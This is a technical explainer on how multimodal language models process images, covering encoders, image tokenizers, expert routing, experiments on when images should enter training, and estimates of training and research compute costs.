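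Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) calls this component a "hierarchical patch encoder", while Hugging Face contrasts it with the separate encoders of other models. They disagree mostly about the word "encoder". Each patch appears to go through the component on its own, so patches first exchange information inside the language model. In that respect, Inkling is much closer to the single-matrix design than to Kimi K3.

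### Images as tokens from a fixed list

Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, treated pictures almost exactly like text. Its image tokenizer, a network trained beforehand to compress and rebuild pictures, replaced each small region with the number of the closest match in a list of 8,192 learned patterns. With one number per patch, the dog photograph would become 256 whole numbers between 1 and 8,192. Chameleon itself turned a 512 by 512 pixel picture into 1,024 numbers, one for every 16 by 16 pixel region.

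The language model has a vector for each image code, as it does for each text token, and can predict the next code as it predicts the next text token. The training loss therefore covers images as well as text. Training updates all the language model's weights but leaves the image tokenizer frozen. The model can also generate image codes, which the tokenizer's decoder turns back into pixels.

The compression is severe, from 4,704 bits for a patch of 588 numbers, at the usual eight bits each, to 13 bits for one of 8,192 codes. Much of the lost information is redundant because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but the detail in small print isn't. Meta acknowledged that its tokenizer reconstructed text-heavy images poorly and that this limited how well Chameleon could read. Training was also unstable because text and image tokens pulled the same weights in different directions until the values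 inside the network grew too large. Meta had to add extra normalisation to keep those values within a range.

Naver's *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* combines two of these designs. It has a tokenizer that produces discrete codes and an ordinary vision encoder to improve perception. It uses both for image editing.

### What "native" and "early fusion" leave open

"Native" refers only to when joint training began, so Kimi K3 can be natively multimodal and still have a vision encoder. The encoder makes up about 0.014% of the model.

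Youtu-VL 2.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from Tencent's Youtu Lab, combines a natively multimodal language model with an encoder first trained for another model. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes training on 15.2 trillion tokens, with a fixed quota of image-and-text examples in every step from the first. Tencent took the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and trained it further along with the rest of the model.

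Kimi K2.5 fits the term "natively multimodal" least well. Moonshot AI first trained the image encoder, paired with a small language model, on about a trillion tokens of captions, object locations and text found in images. A very short second step trained only the connector between the encoder and the large language model. Joint training then updated both the encoder and the large model over 15 trillion tokens. The large model started joint training as a nearly finished Kimi K2, which had a pre-training run of 15 trillion text tokens, so images were introduced about halfway through its total training.

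In the same report, Moonshot AI tests when to introduce images, calling the first token "early" and the halfway point "mid". K2.5's training history is closer to "mid" by these definitions, although Moonshot AI presents the model as the result of early fusion. "Added vision" would also be misleading, since K2.5 had 15 trillion tokens of joint training, vastly more than LLaVA. The number of joint tokens and the starting checkpoint describe K2.5 better than "early fusion" or "added vision" does.

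"Early fusion" can also refer to where the network combines images and text. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) define three types of fusion by architecture. In late fusion, encoders feed a language model through a shallow connector. In mid fusion, image features enter the intermediate layers of a shared network. In early fusion, one network processes all inputs in a single space without independent encoders. They count only mid and early fusion as native.

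They classify Kimi K2.5 as mid fusion based on its architecture, while its developer calls it "early" based on timing. The "mid" label is doubtful because K2.5's encoder feeds a connector, which feeds the language model at its input, as in LLaVA, rather than at intermediate layers. Qwen3-VL fits the definition much better because it does inject image features partway through the model. K2.5 differs from LLaVA mainly in how long its parts trained together.

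| Model | When images entered training | What turns pixels into vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | After text training had ended | CLIP encoder, frozen |
| Kimi K2.5 | After about 15 trillion text tokens | Encoder started from SigLIP, then trained further |
| Youtu-VL 2.0 | From the first step | Encoder from Qwen3-VL, trained further |
| Kimi K3 | During pre-training, with no later alignment stage | Encoder trained from random weights |
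| Inkling | During pre-training | Four-layer stack, one patch at a time |
| Chameleon | From the first step | Image tokenizer, frozen |

Alibaba's descriptions of Qwen3.5 mostly concern when images entered training. Alibaba calls the model natively multimodal and says it learned from trillions of vision-language tokens. The Hugging Face model card for Qwen3.5 397B A17B refers to "early fusion training on multimodal tokens". These descriptions don't establish whether training began from an existing text model or where any encoder came from.

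Meta used "early fusion" for Llama 4, but the model still has a vision encoder. Meta said at launch that it based the encoder on MetaCLIP, its own version of CLIP, and trained it separately alongside a frozen Llama model. The smaller Muse Glimmer also pairs a language model with an encoder, according to *Youtu-VL 2.0*. These examples don't show how Meta built Muse Spark Open, but they are a good reason not to assume that "natively multimodal" in its model card means it has no encoder.

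### What resolution costs

LLaVA and Chameleon resized every image to a fixed square. Later systems cut large images into fixed-size tiles and processed each one separately. Moonshot AI's encoders process each image at its original resolution. According to the *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder cuts each image into patches, flattens them and joins them into one sequence, so images of different sizes can share a batch.

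The number of vectors then grows with the area of the picture. With patches of 14 pixels and two-by-two merging, each vector covers 28 by 28 pixels:

image tokens ≈ (width ÷ 28) × (height ÷ 28)

A screenshot of 1,792 by 1,008 pixels gives 128 × 72 = 9,216 patches, or 2,304 tokens after merging, which is 36 times as many as the dog photograph. Doubling both sides of an image quadruples the count. At the encoder's maximum of roughly 3,584 by 3,584 pixels, one image takes 16,384 tokens, and 64 such images would fill Kimi K3's context of about a million tokens.

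Merging cuts part of the computation by more than a factor of four. Some layers of a language model compare positions in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length. For the screenshot, merging reduces the number of pairs from about 85 million to 5.3 million.

Most of the computation for an image happens in the language model, where each image token passes through the same 104 billion active parameters as a word does. The encoder processes four patches for each of those tokens. At 401 million parameters per patch, that comes to about 1.6 billion, or 1.5% of the language model's share. This ignores the work of comparing patches with one another, which becomes substantial for very large images. Removing the encoder would therefore save little computation unless it also reduced the number of tokens.

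Inkling's larger patches reduce the number of tokens. In its own evaluations, Thinking Machines Lab enlarged smaller images before processing them, at most doubling their length and capping the long side at 2,048 pixels. The screenshot would grow to 2,048 by 1,152 pixels and take about 1,500 tokens, with patches 40 pixels on each side. Each token represents roughly twice as many pixels as one of Kimi K3's.

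Video multiplies the number of tokens by the number of frames. To reduce this, Kimi K2.5's encoder takes groups of four consecutive frames, mixes information across their patches and then averages each patch over the four frames. A minute of video at two frames per second and 448 by 448 pixels would take 30,720 tokens as separate pictures, but takes 7,680 after averaging. Averaging can lose fine differences between frames, which matters more for fast motion, such as a tennis serve, than for a lecture.

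### How experts come to specialise by modality

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router handles image vectors like any others, scoring each expert by comparing the token's vector with a learned vector for that expert. Image vectors have different statistical patterns from text vectors, so even a nearly random router sends them to some experts slightly more often. Only the chosen experts learn from a given token. The experts that receive more image tokens get better at processing them, and training raises those experts' scores for similar tokens, which increases the initial imbalance.

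Developers limit this kind of concentration because an overloaded expert slows down the whole system. A common method adds a small correction to each expert's score, raising the correction when the expert gets too few tokens and lowering it when the expert gets too many. But the total number of tokens can be balanced across experts even when the image tokens are distributed very unevenly.

Youtu-VL 2.0 has 128 experts in most layers and picks 8 per token, so if the load is balanced, each expert handles one token in sixteen. Suppose a batch has a million tokens and a tenth of them come from images. Each expert should get 62,500 tokens. The image tokens need 800,000 expert assignments in total, which about thirteen experts could supply while the other 115 processed only text. The load would still be balanced across all 128 experts. But if a customer then sent a batch made up mostly of scanned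 pages, those thirteen experts would be overloaded and the rest would have little to do.

Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 has separate experts for text and images and routes each kind of token only to its own experts, so the specialisation is built in. Kimi K3 uses one set of load-balancing corrections for all tokens, which leaves experts free to specialise by modality as long as the total load is balanced across them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses separate corrections for text and images.

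Tencent's design for Youtu-VL 2.0 also keeps separate corrections, and requires each expert to process the same fraction of the text tokens as of the image tokens. This pushes the 128 experts towards handling both. To allow specialisation, each of these layers has two more experts that the router doesn't control, one that processes every text token and one that processes every image token. Whether the router or the designer should determine how much to separate text from images is still an open question, and companies with much larger models than Tencent's have chosen differently.

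### Understanding images and producing them

Inkling takes in images and sound but produces only text, as do most large open-weight models described as multimodal. An and colleagues list such models separately from those that also generate images. The largest image-generating model in their list is LongCat-Next, with 68.5 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K2.5, which produces only text, has about a trillion.

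The gap between reading images and producing them comes partly from the training loss. A model whose loss covers only text positions gets no training in producing images. To add that ability, a developer needs a training target for the image positions too. One common method is to use discrete codes as the target, as in Chameleon. The other is diffusion, in which the network learns to remove noise from an image step by step. Transfusion, a 2024 research model, used a next-token loss for text and a diffusion loss for images in a single network.

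The two tasks also need different information. A model can discard the exact texture of the sofa when answering whether the dog is asleep, but it has to keep that texture to redraw the photograph. An encoder that is good for one task can be poor for the other, which helps explain why Naver's model has two image components.

Developers sometimes withhold image generation even when a model is capable of it. Meta trained Chameleon to generate images but released a version that returned only text. A model that outputs only text can still draw by writing code that another program renders. Kimi K3 can produce diagrams and page layouts this way because its training data included vector graphics, web pages and computer-aided designs alongside photographs and scanned text.

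## What experiments show about native training and added vision

Comparing finished models is a poor way to tell whether native training works better than adding vision later, because the models also differ in size, data and post-training. Researchers therefore train many small models that differ in one respect, such as whether they have a vision encoder or when images are introduced during training.

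The published results seem to contradict one another, partly because papers use "early fusion" in two senses. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a model without a vision encoder. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) uses it for a model trained on images from the first step, and all the models in that paper have an encoder that Google had already trained. Evidence that a model can work without an encoder therefore doesn't show when images should enter training.

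Most of the studies compare the models' loss on text, which takes little compute to measure, and only some test the models on questions about pictures. The same designs can rank differently on the two measures.

### Models with and without an encoder

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from random weights, with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters and up to 600 billion training tokens. Their standard mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% interleaved documents (web pages that mix text and pictures) and 10% plain text. One design passed image patches through a single matrix. The other used an encoder built like CLIP but without CLIP's pretrained weights.

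For each design, they fitted a formula that predicts the loss on held-out data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the language model and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict every word exactly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of those terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as parameters and data increase. Without an encoder, α is 0.301 and β is 0.335, so doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 19% and doubling the data cuts the third by 21%.

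Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so each compute budget has a best split between a larger model and more data. With the best split, the loss is proportional to C^−0.0492 without an encoder and C^−0.0494 with one, where C is the number of arithmetic operations. Either way, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The formula predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model, larger than any used in the fit, with an average error of about 0.6%.

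Equal exponents mean only that the two designs improve at the same rate. But their losses were also close, and the encoder-free design did slightly better at small sizes. It also trained faster and used less memory.

Shukor and colleagues then fine-tuned three 1.5-billion-parameter models on LLaVA's image conversations and tested them on five sets of questions about images. The average score was 46.8 for the model with an encoder, 47.6 for the one without, and 48.2 for an encoder-free mixture of experts. The 0.8-point gap between the first two is only weak evidence against using an encoder, and the model with the encoder scored slightly higher on two of the five sets.

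*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, from Meta and New York University, disputes this result. The researchers trained models of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters from scratch and compared them at equal "lifetime compute", which includes any separate training of the encoder. They fine-tuned each model and averaged its scores on 16 sets of questions about images. The encoder-free design scored lower at every size, though it did about as well on text.

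An encoder adds parameters, so they also gave the encoder-free model an extra 0.4 billion, the size of the encoder, by making the language model wider or deeper. That improved its text scores but came nowhere near closing the gap on images. Adding weights that only image tokens use did help, and image-only modules in the first layers of the language model worked about as well as an encoder.

Pre-training the encoder separately didn't help either. When pre-training took 7.4% or 15% of the compute budget, the final model was about as good as one whose encoder had started from random weights. When it took 60%, the final model was clearly worse, because too little compute remained for joint training. This agrees with Moonshot AI's experience with Kimi K3, though the experiments here were much smaller and much better controlled.

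The Meta and NYU researchers give two reasons why Shukor and colleagues found no such gap. The encoder's learning rate may have been too low for the encoder to reach its potential. Shukor and colleagues also averaged the loss over plain text, interleaved documents and captions, which hides a weakness that affects only images. On captions for unseen images, the encoder-free design had a higher loss, and that loss correlated closely with scores on image questions.

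### How much of the loss depends on the image

Even the loss on captions is an indirect measure of vision, because a model can predict much of "a dog asleep on a red sofa" from knowing how captions are usually worded. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, separated this knowledge from the image's contribution by scoring the same text with the real image, with the image cut into squares and shuffled, and with a plain grey image. The difference between the grey and real scores measures the image's contribution. The difference between the shuffled and real scores measures the part of it that depends on arrangement, including reading, since shuffling puts letters out of order.

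Researchers trained encoder-free models of 158 million to 1.04 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. On images of documents, one model's loss fell from 2.35 to 1.52 between the first billion tokens and the last. But replacing the document with a grey rectangle never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so nearly all the apparent progress was in predicting language.

With a frozen, pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder added to the same language model, the real image raised accuracy on digits in answers about documents from 62% to 90%. Without the encoder, the real image added only two or three points. An encoder of the same design that started from random weights gave no advantage on documents over its 8 billion tokens of training. Ge and colleagues take this as consistent with the parity that Shukor and colleagues found, since the encoders Shukor and colleagues used also started from random weights.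 But 8 billion tokens is a very short run. The *Unbundling* models trained for the equivalent of 56 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, and by then models with an encoder trained from scratch did much better than those without one.

In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked how much training an encoder-free model would need to catch up with one that starts from SigLIP 2. They trained mixture-of-experts models in eleven sizes, from 1.1 to 44 billion total parameters, with at most 2.4 billion active. On plain text, the two designs had almost the same loss at every compute budget. On multimodal data, the encoder-free design always had a higher loss, and at the largest budget it needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

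But its loss fell faster. Chen and colleagues extended the two fitted curves, which cross at about 6 × 10^21 operations, with an 80% interval of 4.2 × 10^21 to 1.0 × 10^22. The curves cross earliest for scientific and mathematical material, where the pictures are mostly symbols and simple diagrams, and much later for captions, screenshots and text in images. These results are extrapolations, and they don't count the compute used to pre-train SigLIP 2.

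They also observed why encoder-free models start slowly. When the loss is computed only on text, image tokens receive a training signal only through the text positions that attend to them. Image tokens carry nothing useful at first, so text positions give them little attention. Later in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of attention going to image tokens at one layer jumped from 0.22 to 0.65, and the loss dropped sharply over the same period. A comparison that stops before this jump will make the encoder look more necessary than it is.

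The largest *Unbundling* runs used 2.9 × 10^22 operations, past the predicted crossing, but the encoder-free models still trailed on image questions. The two results can both be right, because Chen and colleagues predicted an average loss and expected reading to catch up late, while the *Unbundling* gap was widest on reading and charts. The *Unbundling* models also trained on far more data than is optimal for their size, which Chen and colleagues estimate delays the crossing to about 1.2 × 10^22 operations.

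Encoder-free models eventually learn to read. When Ge and colleagues applied their shuffling test to released models, three encoder-free families, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, gained 0.53 to 0.76 from the arrangement of a document, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders and only 0.04 to 0.07 for the researchers' own small models. Thinking Machines Lab's decision to build Inkling without a conventional encoder is therefore defensible at its scale, though a buyer should test it on small print first.

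### A law for when images should enter

Liew and colleagues give every model a SigLIP 2 encoder and vary when images enter training. Their models have 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. They start on text, then switch to a mixture of text and captioned images, and training with images from the first step is the special case in which the text-only phase has zero length. The loss follows this law:

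L = L₀ + A × D_base^−α + σ × B₀ × ρ(R) × Φ(D_mix)

They fit it separately to the loss on captions and the loss on plain text, so every constant has two values.

- **L₀** is the loss that no amount of data removes, like E in the formula above.
- **A × D_base^−α** is ordinary learning from data. D_base counts tokens by how useful they are for the loss in question. For the caption loss, a text token is worth only 0.013 of a caption token. For the text loss, a token of caption data is worth 0.44 of a text token.
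- **σ × B₀** is the largest shift that the switch to mixed data can cause. The sign σ is negative for captions, whose loss falls, and positive for text, whose loss rises.
- **ρ(R)** is the fraction of that shift that a given mixture produces, where R is the share of caption data after the switch. It equals kR ÷ (kR + 1 − R), and k measures how strongly captions pull against text.
- **Φ(D_mix)** grows from zero towards one as training on the mixture continues. Liew and colleagues borrowed its form from the equations for reversible chemical reactions.

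The constant k is 1.95 for the caption loss and 0.105 for the text loss, so the two losses respond very differently to R. When captions make up 45% of the mixture, ρ is 0.61 for captions and 0.08 for text. At 78%, it is 0.87 for captions and 0.27 for text. The first captions added therefore bring most of the benefit with little harm, and most of the harm comes from the last ones.

If a developer has a fixed stock of text and captions and chooses only the order, D_base doesn't change because it depends on the totals. The order then affects the losses only through the shift. Introducing images later puts the same captions into a shorter period, which raises R, so the caption loss ends lower and the text loss ends higher.

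Liew and colleagues account for model size by adding a term that falls as the model grows and multiplying B₀ by N^−γ. The fitted γ is 0.5 for captions and practically zero for text. A model four times as large should therefore get half the caption advantage from late images, but the same penalty on text.

### What the timing runs found

Liew and colleagues tested this prediction with 56 billion tokens per run, a little under half of them caption data. The table gives three of their schedules.

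| Model | Schedule | Caption share once images enter | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag | MME | GQA | DocVQA (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300M | Images from the first step | 45% | 1.149 | 3.410 | 36.9% | 67.0% | 41.0% | 3.88 |
| 300M | Three quarters of the text first | 78% | 1.049 | 3.534 | 35.9% | 68.8% | 39.7% | 3.78 |
| 300M | All the text first | 100% | 0.990 | 6.314 | 29.4% | 67.7% | 38.7% | 3.95 |
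| 1B | Images from the first step | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 48.6% | 70.6% | 41.3% | 3.10 |
| 1B | Three quarters of the text first | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 45.7% | 70.9% | 41.6% | 2.67 |
| 1B | All the text first | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 31.4% | 68.4% | 42.1% | 2.80 |

(HellaSwag is a text test with four choices, so guessing gives 25%. MME and GQA ask about pictures. The DocVQA column shows how poorly the model predicted the right answer to a question about a document.)

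The caption advantage of the latest schedule over the earliest shrinks from 0.159 at 300 million parameters to 0.095 at 1 billion, a 40% fall that is close to the 45% the law implies.

But the latest schedule isn't a realistic way to train a model, because once the text runs out, the model trains on captions alone and loses most of its ability to write anything else. Its text loss rises by nearly three, which means the correct token gets about a seventeenth of the probability it had before. Liew and colleagues exclude such extreme mixtures when fitting the text loss because the law doesn't hold for them.

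The schedule before it, which still has 22% text after the switch, is a fairer stand-in for added vision. Compared with training on images from the first step, it lowers the caption loss by 0.100 in the smaller model and 0.063 in the larger one, but raises the text loss by 0.125 and 0.133. In this fairer comparison too, the improvement in caption loss shrinks with model size, while the increase in text loss does not.

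The gain on captions also does not show up clearly in vision tests. At 1 billion parameters, the two realistic schedules differ by no more than 0.3 points on MME and GQA. DocVQA is a partial exception, where the later schedule does noticeably better in the larger model. Liew and colleagues note that the tests disagree between the two sizes, and conclude that early mixing is the better recipe overall. Ge and colleagues' result suggests one reason for the mismatch. A model that has just trained mostly on captions is good at predicting their wording, which lowers the loss whether or not the model uses the picture.

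### Larger tests of the same question

Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison with a much larger budget, using models that generate images as well as describe them. In one set of runs, they trained each model on a trillion tokens in total and introduced images after 0 to 800 billion tokens of plain text. Most vision scores fell steadily as the text phase grew longer. But these runs don't isolate the effect of timing, because the model with the longest text phase trained on only 100 billion visual tokens, while the model with no text phase trained on 500 billion.

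They designed their comparison at 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active, to remove that problem. Both models trained on 2 trillion tokens, but one got no images until 60% of the way through, then got them more densely to reach the same total. The model with images from the start scored 52.9% on language tests, against 51.8% for the late model, and 41.4% on image questions, against 40.7%. The late model was about a point better at reading text and charts.

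The description of the late run is slightly inconsistent. Half of the 2 trillion tokens, or 1 trillion, were visual, but the last 40% of training covers only 800 billion. Whatever the exact figures, the final stage must have consisted almost entirely of images and captions, and Liew and colleagues' results suggest that this alone would hurt the language score. A late run with a lower share of visual data in that stage might have done better.

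Han and colleagues also looked inside the models for a cause. They took checkpoints trained on 0 to 800 billion tokens of text and gave each the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training. Models with more text training had weaker signals from their image-processing weights, and their text tokens attended less to the image. Han and colleagues call this "vision laziness". A model already good at language can lower its loss by predicting from the text, which leaves less pressure to learn from the image.

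Two other studies, using different controls, also favored adding images earlier. *Unbundling* held the number of image examples fixed and found that training on text alone for the first 25% to 75% of the run clearly lowered scores on image questions. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (Keh, Mercat and colleagues, 2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model did 2% better on average over six tasks when images entered 80% of the way through pre-training than when they entered after it ended. Because this comparison covers only late starts, it supports adding images before pre-training ends but is no evidence for including them from the first token.

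Timing has a real but fairly small effect in these experiments. Changing the training mixture mattered more in Han and colleagues' 13.5-billion-parameter models. Increasing the share of text from 50% to 70% and cutting image generation from 25% to 5% raised scores on image questions by 1.7 points, about twice the gain from starting early, and language scores by 1.5 points.

All of these runs were far smaller than a frontier model's training run. The largest *Unbundling* runs used roughly 1/400 of the compute estimated above for Inkling's pre-training. Liew and colleagues' law favours early images more as models grow, but they fitted it on models of at most 3.5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is 800 times that size.

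### Catching up with a trained language model

A developer that adds vision usually has a finished language model already, so comparing the two approaches at equal total compute ignores the main attraction of adding vision, which is reusing that model. Shukor and colleagues tested the more practical case by starting some models from DCLM-1B, a language model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text, and others from random weights, then training both groups on the same multimodal data.

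The native model caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but it could need up to a trillion on interleaved documents and plain text. The difference makes sense if text training helps little with captions, as Liew and colleagues' exchange rate of 0.013 implies, and helps a great deal with documents that are mostly prose.

The native model reached the same loss with less total training if the 2 trillion text tokens are counted. But a company that can download a good language model for free only needs to count the multimodal training, and on that basis native training looks expensive. The test also used a single small model without an encoder, and measured only loss.

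### What images cost a model's text ability

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, estimated how much extra compute a model needs to match a text-only model on text when part of its training goes to images. They trained encoder-free mixtures of experts with up to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens, including the words accompanying the images. For each data mixture, they fitted a curve of text loss against compute and used it to find the compute needed to match the text-only model's loss.

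| Multimodal tokens per text token | Extra compute from simply adding them | Extra compute needed to keep the text loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16.9% |

The last column is smaller than the one before it, probably because the model also learns some language from multimodal data. The figures assume that the developer chooses the best model size for each mixture. A developer that keeps the size fixed might not recover the text loss with the amounts shown. Wu and colleagues also used training loss instead of held-out loss, and did not test mixtures above 0.3.

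The same group then tested whether the content of images harms a model's performance on text. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical text in the same order, but for one model in each pair, they replaced every image with blank padding of the same length. The loss on plain text differed by less than 0.13% at every size. The harm to text performance therefore comes almost entirely from the space that images and captions take up in training, rather than from what the images show.

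The images did help the models predict the text around them. Removing them raised the loss on that text by 3.4% at the smallest budget and by 8.1% at the largest, which was 24 times bigger. The largest model trained with real images also did better on some text-only spatial problems, mainly finding locations, navigating and planning moves. Its advantage on geometry and physical common sense was inconsistent.

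In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion by a different method. They trained models on 520 billion tokens of text plus about as many visual tokens. Models trained on text and video without any words predicted ordinary text as well as a text-only model, or slightly better. Adding captioned images instead made the predictions slightly worse, which Tong and colleagues blame on the captions, because their wording is unlike that of web pages.

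*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) did find that vision and text interfere with each other. Its models turn images into discrete codes, as Chameleon does, and are trained to predict those codes as well as text. Images therefore probably compete more with text for capacity than they do in the *More Than Seeing* models, whose loss covers only text.

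They also saw the kind of collapse that Liew and colleagues describe. When they continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter text-only model on data that was one-fifth text, its text loss jumped and didn't settle. With four-fifths text, the loss behaved as predicted.

### How much image data a model needs

Tong and colleagues concluded that vision needs much more data than language. For each compute budget, they trained models of several sizes and found the number of training tokens that gave the lowest loss. In ordinary networks, this number grew with compute (C) as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision. With ten times the compute, a developer would want 3.4 times as much text but 4.3 times as much visual data.

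The gap widens with model size. By their extrapolation from a 1-billion-parameter model, the best ratio of visual data to text would be 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters and 51 times higher at a trillion, so no single training run could suit both language and vision. A mixture of experts eases the conflict because its scaling exponents are closer together, at 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision.

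Khandelwal and colleagues didn't find this imbalance. In 268 runs with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion total parameters, text and vision both did best when the model and the data grew at about the same rate. Only sound gained more from extra parameters than from extra data. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu and colleagues report the opposite pattern from Tong's. For text that accompanies images, the best number of tokens grew with compute C only as C^0.31 to C^0.38, so most extra compute should go into a larger model.

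These exponents describe three different tasks. Tong and colleagues measured how well a model generates images by removing noise. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how well it predicts image codes and the text beside them, and Wu and colleagues measured how well it predicts only the text. Wu's task is the closest to what most large open-weight models do, so the 51-fold figure has little bearing on them.

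Repeating images is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Khandelwal and colleagues trained models on 5 billion unique visual tokens for up to five passes. Beyond about two passes, the benefit was negligible, and at every model size five passes did worse than a single pass over roughly 15 billion unique tokens. They found the same pattern for audio, whereas earlier research had found that text tolerates more repetition. A developer short of images would do better to collect new ones or enlarge the model than to make more than two passes over the same ones.

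## What these models cost to train and run

A developer pays for research, the final training run and, if it hosts the model itself, serving (also called inference). Research includes the experiments, failed runs and abandoned models that come before the final run, which produces the released weights. Of these three costs, a company hosting somebody else's open-weight model pays only for serving, so the size of the other two determines how much it avoids spending.

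### The final run for Inkling

Of the roughly six operations that training takes per active parameter per token, two are the multiplication and addition that happen when the model processes the token, and the other four go on computing gradients. For Inkling's 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, the total is:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

Turning this into money requires a speed and a price. Nvidia's H100, an older chip that many companies still rent, can in theory do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at a precision common in training. Real runs reach only part of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak, and rents for $2 an hour:

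1.1 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 7.7 million chip-hours

7.7 million × $2 ≈ $15 million

Ten thousand chips would finish the training run in about a month. Kimi K3 has 2.5 times as many active parameters, so training it on the same number of tokens would cost about $39 million.

The 40% figure is somewhat optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used the same method to price models from two Chinese companies, assuming 15% to 35% of peak speed and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The chip was the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections, so a company with better hardware might exceed 35%. The table applies the paper's assumptions to Inkling.

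| Assumptions | Share of peak speed | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example above | 40% | $2.00 | 7.7 million | $15 million |
| Denain and Wu, cheapest | 35% | $1.50 | 8.9 million | $13 million |
| Denain and Wu, middle | 25% | $2.25 | 12.4 million | $28 million |
| Denain and Wu, dearest | 15% | $3.00 | 20.7 million | $62 million |

These figures cover only pre-training. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume the chips run at 5% to 20% of peak speed during this stage in their main text, and at 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, each operation costs four times as much as in the $15 million example. A developer that used a fifth as many operations for reinforcement learning as for pre-training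 would then spend about $12 million more.

### Why research costs more than the run

Denain and Wu, of the research group Epoch AI, compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on computing for research and development at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, and the final runs of its released models made up 9.6% of it. MiniMax and Z.ai are a better guide to open-weight developers because both release model weights. They had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

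The company spent the rest of the money on small-scale experiments, synthetic data, tests of ideas it had not yet committed to, and models it never released. K2-Horizon's six models took 58 training runs, which gives some idea of how much of this work there is.

These percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate the computation behind several models, and one of MiniMax's video generators accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run total. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on video.

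If the same shares held for Thinking Machines Lab, a final training run costing $15 million to $28 million would imply spending roughly $70 million to $290 million on research computing. Part of that research would also benefit the company's later models, but becoming a company that can produce Inkling clearly costs more than $15 million.

Staff come on top. Epoch AI breaks down three companies' expenses, in millions of dollars:

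| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research computing, including final runs | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with everything else) | 48 | 72 |
| Everything else | | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

At the two Chinese companies, staff cost a third to two fifths as much as research computing. The Anthropic column is the least certain because it relies on press reports of the company's projections. The MiniMax figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy, since Epoch AI gives nearly the same research spending for nine months here as Denain and Wu give for twelve.

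A company that follows others should be able to skip some experiments by reading their papers, studying their models' behaviour, training on their outputs, or learning that something is possible. Final training runs should therefore take a larger share of its research computing than they do at OpenAI. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

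### Anthropic's disclosure

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer. Many took considerably fewer. The count includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov commented there that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have exceeded 10^26, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

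At the speed and price in the first example, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. In the extreme case, where all of them are reinforcement learning at 10% of peak speed, they would cost about $560 million. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A run at the 10^26 limit would therefore cost about 3% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in those six months, or 13% in the extreme case. Anthropic's computing bill has since risen to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

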